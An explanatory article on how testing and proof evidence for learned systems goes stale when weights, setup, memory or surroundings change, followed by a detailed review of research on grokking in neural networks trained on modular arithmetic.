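# Verifying learned systems whose behaviour changes after training or deployment

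## What can change in a learned system, and when?

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and large language models are all learned systems. Before people rely on one for something dangerous, such as landing an aircraft or identifying a military target, they want evidence that it works. They get it by testing the system or by proving things about it mathematically, and both methods examine the system as it is at the time. Many learned systems change afterwards, because their developers train them further, because they keep learning in use, or because the software or the world around them changes while the core of the system stays the same. Whether the old evidence still applies depends on which of these has happened.

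### Weights, training and freezing

Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of connected nodes that do simple arithmetic to produce an answer. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Together the weights determine what the network outputs for any input. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) reports that computer-vision models have hundreds of millions of these adjustable numbers and some language models have billions.

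Training sets the weights. The training algorithm gives the network an example for which people have supplied the right answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a large set of examples, called the training set, often going through the whole set many times.

A network can perform perfectly on its training set and still be useless, because with enough weights it can in effect store the answers. Developers therefore hold back a test set, examples that play no part in training, and measure the error on those. Correct performance on examples outside the training set is called generalisation. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses the term for good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training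 set, meaning the same mix of situations. In this sense, generalisation does not cover performance in a quite different mix.

Freezing a model means no longer adjusting its weights. A frozen model is a file of numbers, so an engineer can copy it, store it, and check digit by digit that the installed copy matches the tested one. EASA distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model", which engineers produce by converting the trained model for the hardware it will run on. The conversion may, for instance, round each weight to fewer digits so that the network fits on a small onboard computer. The two models then differ slightly, so tests of the trained model do not fully verify the inference model.

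Engineers also cannot review weights the way they review ordinary software. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a conventional designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can trace each part of the design back to its purpose. The weights of a trained network cannot be traced this way, because nobody wrote a requirement for any single weight. An engineer can read the changed lines of conventional code and work out what they affect, but cannot do the same by comparing two lists of a hundred million weights. Most evidence about a network is therefore about how one particular list of weights behaves.

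### What a test or a proof takes for granted

In an invented example, a camera system on a patrol ship labels each vessel in view as civilian or military. Its network scores each image from 0 to 1 for "military", and the system reports a military vessel when the score reaches 0.8. An authority will approve the system only if it mislabels at most 1% of civilian vessels. The developers freeze the network and run the system on 10,000 test images of civilian vessels, and it labels 70 of them, or 0.7%, as military. Allowing for chance in the choice of images, the true rate is probably between about 0.5% and 0.9%, so the system passes.

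The true share of civilian vessels that the system labels military, *e*(*w*, *s*, *D*), depends on the weights *w*, the rest of the system's setup *s* (such as the 0.8 threshold and any stored data), and the mix *D* of civilian vessels, distances and weather in the camera's images. The condition is *e*(*w*, *s*, *D*) ≤ 0.01. The test estimated *e* for one combination of *w*, *s* and *D*.

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement, by proof, analysis or test. The run on 10,000 images is verification by test. Proof needs a property, a precise statement about inputs and outputs that someone can prove or refute. EASA supplies a good example in its definition of a stable model:

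‖*x*′ − *x*‖ < δ ⇒ ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖ < ε

Here *f* is the function that the network computes, *x* and *x*′ are any two inputs from a defined input space, and δ and ε are small positive numbers. If two images differ by less than δ, their scores must differ by less than ε. For the vessel classifier, engineers might choose δ as a barely visible change in the pixels and ε as 0.05. One pair of images that breaks this rule refutes the property, while a proof covers every pair, which no finite test can do. But changing the network's weights changes *f*, and the proof does not cover the new function. The 1% condition is harder to prove because it depends on *D*, and nobody can write down exactly which vessels will sail past in which weather, so the developers have to sample.

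Validation means showing that the system does what its users need in its real setting. The developers would test the camera at sea with watch officers to find out whether its labels help them. A system could meet the 1% condition and still fail validation, for example by giving its labels too late to be useful. Validation therefore depends on the weights, the setup and the surroundings.

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that the evidence is sufficient for a stated use. The authority relies on the ship carrying the system the developers tested and using it in the conditions the evidence covers.

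The meanings of "verification" and "validation" vary between fields. The Department of Defense guidebook takes its definitions from modelling and simulation, where verification means checking a model against its developer's specifications and validation means checking it against the real world. Machine-learning engineers also call the data for tuning the training process a "validation set", which has little to do with validation in the sense used here.

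These activities all assume that a successful test remains informative unless someone formally changes the system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) call this assumption evidence currency in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, and drew it, with seven others, from a review of 240 documented testing practices. In their account, confidence in a system in service needs a claim, some evidence, and an argument that connects the two. If the system changes without a new test, the evidence is still an accurate record of the test, but the argument from the test to the system in use fails.

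### Late change during training

Networks can improve unevenly during training. In the phenomenon called grokking, generalisation appears long after the network fits its training examples. Suppose that after two days the vessel network labels every training image correctly, but the system still misclassifies 8% of the civilian vessels in the test set. The developers leave the training running, and in the third week the error drops below 1%. The weights have changed even though the program and the data have not, so a test on day two is weak evidence of how the network will perform in week three.

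If the developers freeze the network after training and test the final weights, they are testing the same network that will be used. The evidence is unreliable if they test a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) and install a later one. A long flat stretch in the test error also doesn't prove that further training will do nothing. Late change during training is therefore mainly a problem for people who want to predict what a training run will produce, and the history of the run matters much less to someone testing the finished network.

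### Versioned updates

After release, developers often collect data from use, train the network further and issue the result as a new frozen model. Large language models have generally worked this way. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations with users don't change the weights, and what developers learn from those conversations affects only the next version. An outside evaluator can therefore test a model and expect users to get the same one. However, the post says companies disclose little about how often they update their models, so people outside the developer may not know when a model has changed.

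The FAA calls systems that stay static in operation "learned AI". A designer may retrain such a system on data recorded in service, but each new version goes through safety assurance before it flies, and the effort this takes limits how often the designer can release one.

After a season at sea, the patrol ship has collected thousands of new images, many showing a type of grey fishing boat that version 1 kept mistaking for a naval craft. The developers train version 2 with these images, and it handles the fishing boats well. But it may no longer recognise ferries, because training on new data can destroy earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The 0.7% result applies only to version 1, and version 2 has no equivalent result yet. Version 2 is fixed once trained, however, so the developers can test it for as long as they like while version 1 stays in service.

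### Online adaptation

In online adaptation, the weights change during use in response to the data the system receives. EASA calls this online, continual or adaptive learning, and an article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare gives "test-time training" as another name. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US medical regulator, uses "continual machine learning" more broadly, for any model with a defined process for changing its behaviour, so that the same input may give a different output afterwards. The glossary notes that developers typically validate such changes. A medical product described as "adaptive" may therefore receive only versioned updates, and the label alone does not establish whether someone examines the new weights before they are used.

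Suppose the watch officers can correct the camera's labels, and each correction adjusts the weights at once. The ship spends a month outside a naval base, where nearly every contact is a warship, and the corrections gradually push the network towards "military". When the ship returns to a fishing ground, the system misclassifies 3% of civilian vessels, although nobody has issued a new version. The weights that passed the test survive only if the developers kept a copy. A second ship started with an identical system but spent the month among container ships, so its network now differs from both the original and the first ship's. Even a fresh test on one ship would therefore provide little evidence about the other.

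The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify every version of a system that keeps learning, so assurance has to address the learning process instead. It treats this as a research topic. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that evaluations of such systems go out of date through ordinary use, but that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models.

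The Pentagon's developmental test office states on a public web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that these systems evolve continuously by design, "making fixed configurations for testing a thing of the past". This seems too strong as a description of learned systems in general, because an operator can keep a frozen model's weights fixed. The office's advice to continue testing after a system enters service is still sound, partly because other things can change while the weights stay the same.

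### Change with fixed weights

A system's behaviour can change even when its network's weights do not. Memory is a common cause. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, it looks the information up, which, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, does not change the weights. Storing information outside the weights also makes some faults easier to repair, because an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

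The problem is most visible in AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. Richard and colleagues list instructions, tools, operating rules, memory and accumulated data as things that can change an agent's behaviour while the model version stays the same. In one of their illustrative scenarios, a system maintains a picture of maritime traffic from one watch to the next. It gives the relieving officer its own earlier inferences mixed with observations, and the officer cannot tell them apart. None of this stored material existed during the original tests, but the software and its version number are the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory would defeat the system's purpose.

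Tools can also change without notice. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate AI agents, warns that the meaning of a tool's interface may change this way, and that a claim made at release can become outdated even if the system never fails a release test. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) provides some field evidence from one deployed agent, whose performance changed outside the recorded releases. The measurements needed care because changes in who was reviewing the agent's work had concealed a real improvement. A change of reviewers can also account for part of an apparent change in a system.

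The world outside the system can also change. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those used to train or test it. The FDA glossary calls a gradual shift "data drift", and gives changing patient populations and disease trends as medical examples.

All of this can happen to the vessel classifier while its network stays frozen. An officer might lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 to avoid missing warships, so the system misclassifies more civilian vessels as warships. The system might store a doubtful label for a distant trawler and treat it the next day as an established fact. Or the ship might move to a coast where the ferries are grey. In the notation above, the lower threshold and the stored label change *s*, the grey ferries change *D*, and *w* stays the same. Running the original 10,000 images through the network with the original threshold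 would still give 0.7%, so repeating that test would reveal none of these changes. A proof of the network's stability would also still hold, but it would not show whether the system still meets the 1% condition.

The tested network is therefore still in use, but the whole system in its surroundings is no longer the one that was tested. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the components that each piece of evidence depends on, including the model, instructions, tools, memory and data, along with the operating conditions and a review date. A change to one component then affects only the evidence that depends on it, and the response can range from a note in the record to a retest. For the vessel classifier, the entry for the 0.7% result would list version 1 of the weights, the 0.8 threshold, an empty memory, and the waters and weather in the test images. The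 officer's lowering of the threshold would have triggered a retest, even though the network had not changed.

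## What is grokking, and what happens inside the network?

Researchers at OpenAI first reported grokking, or delayed generalisation, in January 2022, in small networks they had trained on arithmetic. Arithmetic is convenient to study because there are few examples and the researchers know the rule. Other researchers have since examined the inner workings of such networks to find out how they calculate.

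### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, the type of network that large language models use, mostly on modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round when they reach a limit, the modulus. A clock face works modulo 12, so 11 + 2 = 1. The tasks included addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96. They also included combining two reorderings of five objects.

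For each task, the researchers listed every possible equation, picked a random share for training and held back the rest as a test set. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network had to learn how the symbols relate from the equations alone.

In the team's best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97, where *x*/*y* is the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. It trained on half of the equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights. On the held-back equations, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. Loss, the number that training reduces, is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. On the held-back equations, loss rose from about step 100 to about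 step 100,000 before it fell.

Engineers usually stop training when the test loss starts to rise. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the OpenAI team found grokking because one member went on holiday and forgot to stop a training run. The name comes from "grok", a verb the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something completely.

The length of the delay depended on the amount of data. In the reordering task, when the network trained on about 25–30% of the equations, using 1% less data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For one polynomial, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never generalised within the allowed steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table. With weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network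 needed less than half as much data to generalise as with most other changes the team tried. But the team left weight decay out of the division run to show how late generalisation can begin, so grokking does not always require it.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different networks. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a network simpler than a transformer on 20% of the additions modulo 97. It fitted the training set at step 1,000 and reached 99% test accuracy at step 33,000. Among five runs that differed only in their random starting point, one did not generalise until step 212,000 and another still had not by step 400,000.

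### How a network adds with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and studied its weights. The network turned each number into waves and combined them to get the answer.

The method is easiest to picture as a clock face with *P* hours, where *P* is the modulus. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, with *w* = 2π*k*/*P*. The whole number *k*, the frequency, sets how many hours round the face each increase of 1 moves. The network represents the position by two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which rise and fall like waves as *a* increases. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the standard trigonometric identities do this:

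cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

The network outputs the *c* with the highest score. A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns. The angle here is *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*P* turns, so the score is 1 only if *P* divides *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*). Because *P* is prime and *k* is between 1 and *P* − 1, *P* must then divide *a* + *b* − *c*, which is the condition for *c* to equal *a* + *b* modulo *P*.

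Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with *k* = 1. Each hour is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of the number 2. The first identity gives the same result in coordinates: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The scores for all seven answers, with *k* = 1 and then with *k* = 2, are:

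| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Either frequency alone picks out 2, but the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. When the network adds the two waves, they reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere, so its lead over the next-best answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding waves matters more with a larger modulus. Modulo 113, the wave with *k* = 14 gives an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, but the wave with *k* = 35 gives it −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

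A sum of five such cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. These deletions are the most convincing evidence that the network relied on the waves. The close fit could be a coincidence, but it is hard to see why else the deletions would have such opposite effects.

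### Three phases of training

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back over the training run and measure how much of it was present at each point. They looked for progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and have a causal connection to it. They defined two:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the network's scores except a constant and the waves at the five key frequencies. A low value means that the wave algorithm works by itself.
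- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after deleting only those waves. A low value means that the network can answer the training examples without the wave algorithm, so it must have memorised them.

The run then divided into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
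| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the network learns the answers to its roughly 3,800 training pairs and does not use the waves. During circuit formation, it builds the wave algorithm (a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation). Training and test loss stay flat for 8,000 epochs in this phase, while excluded loss rises because the network relies more and more on the waves, even for examples it had memorised.

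Nanda and colleagues attribute the shift to weight decay. The sum of the squared weights falls as the network comes to rely on the wave algorithm, which suggests that the algorithm needs smaller weights than thousands of memorised answers do. In the cleanup phase, the wave algorithm is complete and the memorised answers only add to the size of the weights, so weight decay removes them. There are several competing explanations for why this takes as long as it does.

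The test score jumps only during cleanup because, until then, the memorised answers interfere with the waves. For a training pair, the memorised part of the network and the waves both raise the right answer's score, but for a new pair the memorised part adds scores unrelated to the right answer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up study, describes this as noise that heavily hampers the general algorithm.

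Gradual change can then produce a jump in test accuracy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for a new pair the waves put the right answer 1 point ahead of a wrong one, while the noise puts the wrong one 8 points ahead. Over thousands of epochs, the lead from the waves grows to 3 and the lead from the noise shrinks to 4. The network still gives the wrong answer, and test accuracy does not change, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. When the lead from the noise falls below 3, the network gives the right answer. The same weights produce the scores for every pair, so many pairs are likely to switch to the right answer at about the same time.

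The training run fits this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy rose earlier than it did in the intact network. Quanta Magazine reports another experiment, in which a University of Maryland team put errors into the training data. The network first memorised the wrong answers, but after grokking it answered those questions correctly.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found gradual change using a different measure. They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and recorded how evenly the outgoing weights were spread over a layer of 256 neurons (the nodes of the network), with 1 meaning perfectly even. The figure was 0.997 when the network first fitted its training set. It had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and it hardly changed afterwards, so most of the reorganisation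 happened while test accuracy was still poor.

However, these measurements do not give a general warning of grokking. Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from the finished network, so they could calculate their two measures only in hindsight. They suggest checking all 56 possible frequencies instead, but this requires knowing that the network will solve the task with waves. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. A live monitor for a network that recognises ships would need some equivalent of the key frequencies, and nobody has worked out the algorithm such a network uses in this much detail.

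### What later work corrected

Nanda and colleagues repeated the run from four other random starting points. Each network finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. All of the networks used waves, though at different frequencies. Later researchers mostly agree that the network uses waves but have disputed how it combines the two numbers.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks on addition modulo 59. One was a standard transformer and seemed to add angles as described above, a method they named Clock. In the other they fixed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes. This network seemed to average the two points on the circle instead. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum fall on the same line through the centre,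 so the line identifies the answer. They called this method Pizza, and its scores follow a slightly different formula:

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor makes the scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Modulo 7 with *k* = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4, whose points are neighbours. It is only 0.22 for 0 + 3, because the points are almost opposite each other and their average is close to the centre, where the lines meet. A network with this factor makes more mistakes on nearly opposite pairs unless it also uses other frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the second network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for Clock. Quanta Magazine reports that only about 40% of the algorithms the team's networks learned were versions of Clock or Pizza, and that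 the researchers could not decipher the rest.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are two algorithms. They analysed hundreds of circuits, as well as networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped all the neurons with the same frequency and plotted the activity of the whole group, rather than looking at neurons one by one. The supposed Clock and Pizza networks produced nearly identical discs, the shape that comes from adding points rather than angles. They conclude that the pure Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

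Some of the same researchers had already proposed a single description of all these networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only one candidate is in every group. On this account, if a network has a trainable representation of its inputs or more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies it needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

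The choice of analysis can also hide an algorithm. Researchers had thought that networks used a messier method for multiplication than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to analysing multiplication with waves suited to addition. The network represents each number as a power of a fixed base, so that multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so 4 × 5 is 3⁹, which equals 6.

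Two networks with the same algorithm and similar test scores can still respond differently to damage or further training. In the experiments by Sager and colleagues, every training method that produced grokking led to the same wave computation, but in circuits of different sizes. The standard method used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons and reached 99.8% test accuracy, while a modified one used 254 and reached 97.6%. The larger circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random, but the smaller ones learned subtraction about twice as fast.

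### How often grokking occurs

Much of the early evidence came from a few runs. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking in arithmetic modulo 113 when they trained on 30–50% of the input pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. A suitable amount of data does not guarantee grokking. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), 0, 11 and 16 out of 16 runs grokked for three different selections of training data.

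Whether a network groks can depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights from 300 random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, then repeated every run with only the order of addition changed. Grokking occurred in 74 runs the first time and 81 the second, but the outcome changed for 49 of the seeds. A developer who reruns the same program on the same data may therefore get a network that behaves quite differently, and would need to test the new network from scratch.

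A larger study followed. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, used tasks that are fully enumerable, meaning that the researcher can list and check every possible input. Each task was a table of only 100 cells. Running a network on all 100 inputs establishes exactly what that version does, so here a test is as conclusive as a proof. The study comprised 360 runs with transformers of about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights, plus 44 control runs. Each condition had 12 runs at each size, and the numbers that grokked included:

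| Condition | 12,000 weights | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no rows held back | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Addition, one row held back | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Addition, two rows held back | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition, three rows held back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mismatched codes, moderate | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Mismatched codes, severe | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition, weight decay 0.01 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Addition, weight decay 0.1 or 0.3 (each) | 12 | 12 | 12 |

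Ootani counted a run as grokked when test accuracy reached 70% at two consecutive checks, with no minimum delay. The figures therefore include networks that generalised early as well as those that generalised late.

In the second to fourth conditions, the training set left out every equation with a particular number in a particular position, so the network could not learn what that number meant there. Ootani calculated that the best score any method could expect was 71%, 43% and 14% with one, two and three missing rows, respectively. No run exceeded its limit by more than chance would explain. Networks almost never grokked with two or three missing rows, which is unsurprising because those limits are below the 70% threshold. The limits are useful because they depend only on the task, so they apply to a network of any size.

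The effect of network size was clearer in the tasks with mismatched codes, where the same digit could stand for one value in the first position and another in the second. When the two codes matched, networks of all three sizes grokked, though the median time rose from 700 epochs for the smallest to 2,300 for the largest. With a moderate mismatch, 7 of the 12 smallest networks grokked and none of the largest did.

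The 44 control runs tested whether the training settings, chosen for the small network, were wrong for the large one. Smaller weight updates, or three times as many epochs, led to grokking in at most 1 of 12 runs with the moderate mismatch. For this kind of task, success rates measured on the small network would have greatly overestimated how often the large one generalised.

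## Why is the learning delayed, and can the delay be predicted?

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay in grokking as the number of epochs between reaching 99% accuracy on the training examples and reaching 98% on held-out ones. An explanation must account for why training keeps changing a network that already answers every training example correctly, and why the change takes so long. Many explanations rely on weight decay, which a short calculation shows could cause a long delay.

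Weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − *ηλ*) at each step. The learning rate *η* sets how large each adjustment is, and *λ* sets the strength of the decay. Once the network fits its training examples, the remaining error hardly moves the weights. Suppose that decay alone then shrinks the part of the network that memorised the answers, and that the network generalises when this part reaches a twentieth of its original size. The number of steps *t* follows from:

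(1 − *ηλ*)ᵗ = 1/20, so *t* ≈ ln(20)/(*ηλ*)

Since ln(20) is about 3, this takes 3,000 steps when *η* = 0.001 and *λ* = 1, and 30,000 steps when *λ* = 0.1. The number of steps depends much less on the amount of shrinking than on the strength of the decay, because a 400-fold reduction takes only twice as long as a twentyfold one.

### Weights that start too large

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the delay to the overall size of the weights, measured by the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). They trained networks with the norm held fixed at different values and recorded the training and test loss. Training loss was high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones, so its graph against the norm is L-shaped. Test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm and rose on both sides, so its graph is U-shaped.

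A network that starts with too large a norm soon fits the training examples. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm until it reaches the bottom of the U. This takes about ln(*w*₀/*w*c) divided by the rate of decay, where *w*₀ is the starting norm and *w*c is the best one. The formula has the same form as the calculation above.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that learned to copy another network from 100 examples. When they doubled the usual starting weights, the network never generalised without weight decay. It generalised late with weak decay and sooner with strong decay. The time to fit the training examples did not depend on the decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. When they halved the usual weights instead, the network generalised early regardless of weight decay.

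They could also produce grokking on ordinary data. A network for recognising handwritten digits grokked when they increased its starting weights and cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000. Delays were milder in networks for film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, and for molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size. Holding the norm of the weights at a small value almost eliminated grokking in arithmetic. Being able to both create and nearly eliminate the delay is strong evidence that large weights can cause it.

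The same experiments suggest that such delays are unusual in ordinary training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking outside algorithmic tasks is an artefact of greatly inflated starting weights, and that studies without such weights report normal generalisation. But networks do grok arithmetic from ordinary starting weights, which Liu and colleagues attribute to how heavily arithmetic depends on a good internal representation. A network can still recognise about 95% of digits when it represents them poorly, but if it represents numbers poorly, it can only guess at sums it has not seen.

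### Competing circuits and ungrokking

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between a circuit that memorises and one that applies a general method. In the paper, a circuit is efficient if it gives the right answer a high score using small weights. Higher scores reduce the loss on the training examples, while weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually favours the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

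They checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training examples. Training could adjust the strength of each table. The delay disappeared when both tables could strengthen at the same speed. When the table that was correct everywhere was the less efficient one, the simulated network never generalised.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A general method needs no larger weights for 10,000 examples than for 1,000, but memorising needs larger weights with each extra answer. For example, if a general circuit needs 12 units of weight and memorising needs 1 unit per 100 examples, the general circuit becomes more efficient above 1,200 examples. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size. They confirmed the two trends behind it by training some networks on random answers,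 which only memorising can fit, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the general method.

The theory predicted an effect nobody had reported, called ungrokking. If a network has generalised and then trains further on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising again requires smaller weights than the general method, and the network should lose that method. To test this, the researchers trained networks on all 12,769 additions modulo 113 until they got everything right, then continued training on only part of the table. Accuracy on the other sums stayed high if the part was large enough and fell almost to zero if it was not. The switch between the two outcomes was sharp and came at somewhat below 1,500 examples, or about 12% of the table. The strength of the weight decay barely affected the final accuracy, as the theory also predicted, because it changes the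 penalty on the memorising and generalising circuits alike.

Catastrophic forgetting usually involves training on new examples. Here the smaller training set contained no new examples and no errors, and the network lost an ability only because some of the old examples were missing. A developer who continues training a good model on a small selection of its original data therefore cannot assume that it will keep its general abilities.

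Near the critical size, the two circuits can also coexist. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six settled at a middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

Varma and colleagues' theory explains the role of the amount of data better than *Omnigrok* does. It also successfully predicted new effects, which is stronger evidence than fitting known ones. However, the theory may not apply to larger systems. The sharp switch depends on having one group of slow, general circuits and one of fast, memorising circuits, with nothing in between, but Varma and colleagues expect realistic networks to contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. They also concede that their explanation relies on weight decay, although grokking can occur without it.

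### Delays without weight decay

Several later results, like the original division run, show that grokking does not need weight decay. One explanation that does not rely on weight decay is that the network changes how it learns during training. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, summarises the version by Kumar and colleagues (2024). The network starts in a "lazy" regime, in which it roughly keeps its random initial features (the patterns its inner layers respond to) and fits the training examples by changing how it combines those features. It later learns features that suit the task. If the initial features suit the task badly, the network does not generalise until this second stage.

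On this account, grokking needs an intermediate amount of data, enough for the network to learn useful features eventually but little enough for it to fit the examples without them. Kumar and colleagues showed that a network trained with plain gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights to reduce error, generalised late even without weight decay.

A delay does not require new features either. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyses a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary, again without weight decay. The boundary soon points in the right direction, but it can be off-centre if the training examples nearest to it belong mostly to one class. Its offset is *b*/‖**w**‖, where *b* is a learned constant and ‖**w**‖ is the norm of the model's weights. Late in training, *b* settles while the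 norm grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the offset therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

In this model the weights grow as generalisation improves, whereas in *Omnigrok* they shrink. The effect may be rare in practice. Leon reports that, in related work, Das and colleagues mostly found no grokking on standard test data and saw it only when many test examples lay close to the boundary.

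If weight decay is unnecessary, why do networks so often fail to grok without it? According to *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026), Prieto and colleagues (2025) found a numerical cause. Networks turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two possible answers, if the right one leads by *s*, its probability is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). A common number format keeps only about seven digits. At a lead of 17, *e*⁻¹⁷ is about 0.00000004, so the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the loss to zero, and training on that example practically stops.

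Without weight decay to limit them, scores can keep growing until this happens, and the network stays stuck with its memorised answers. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. It explains why some networks never grok, while the other theories explain why some grok late.

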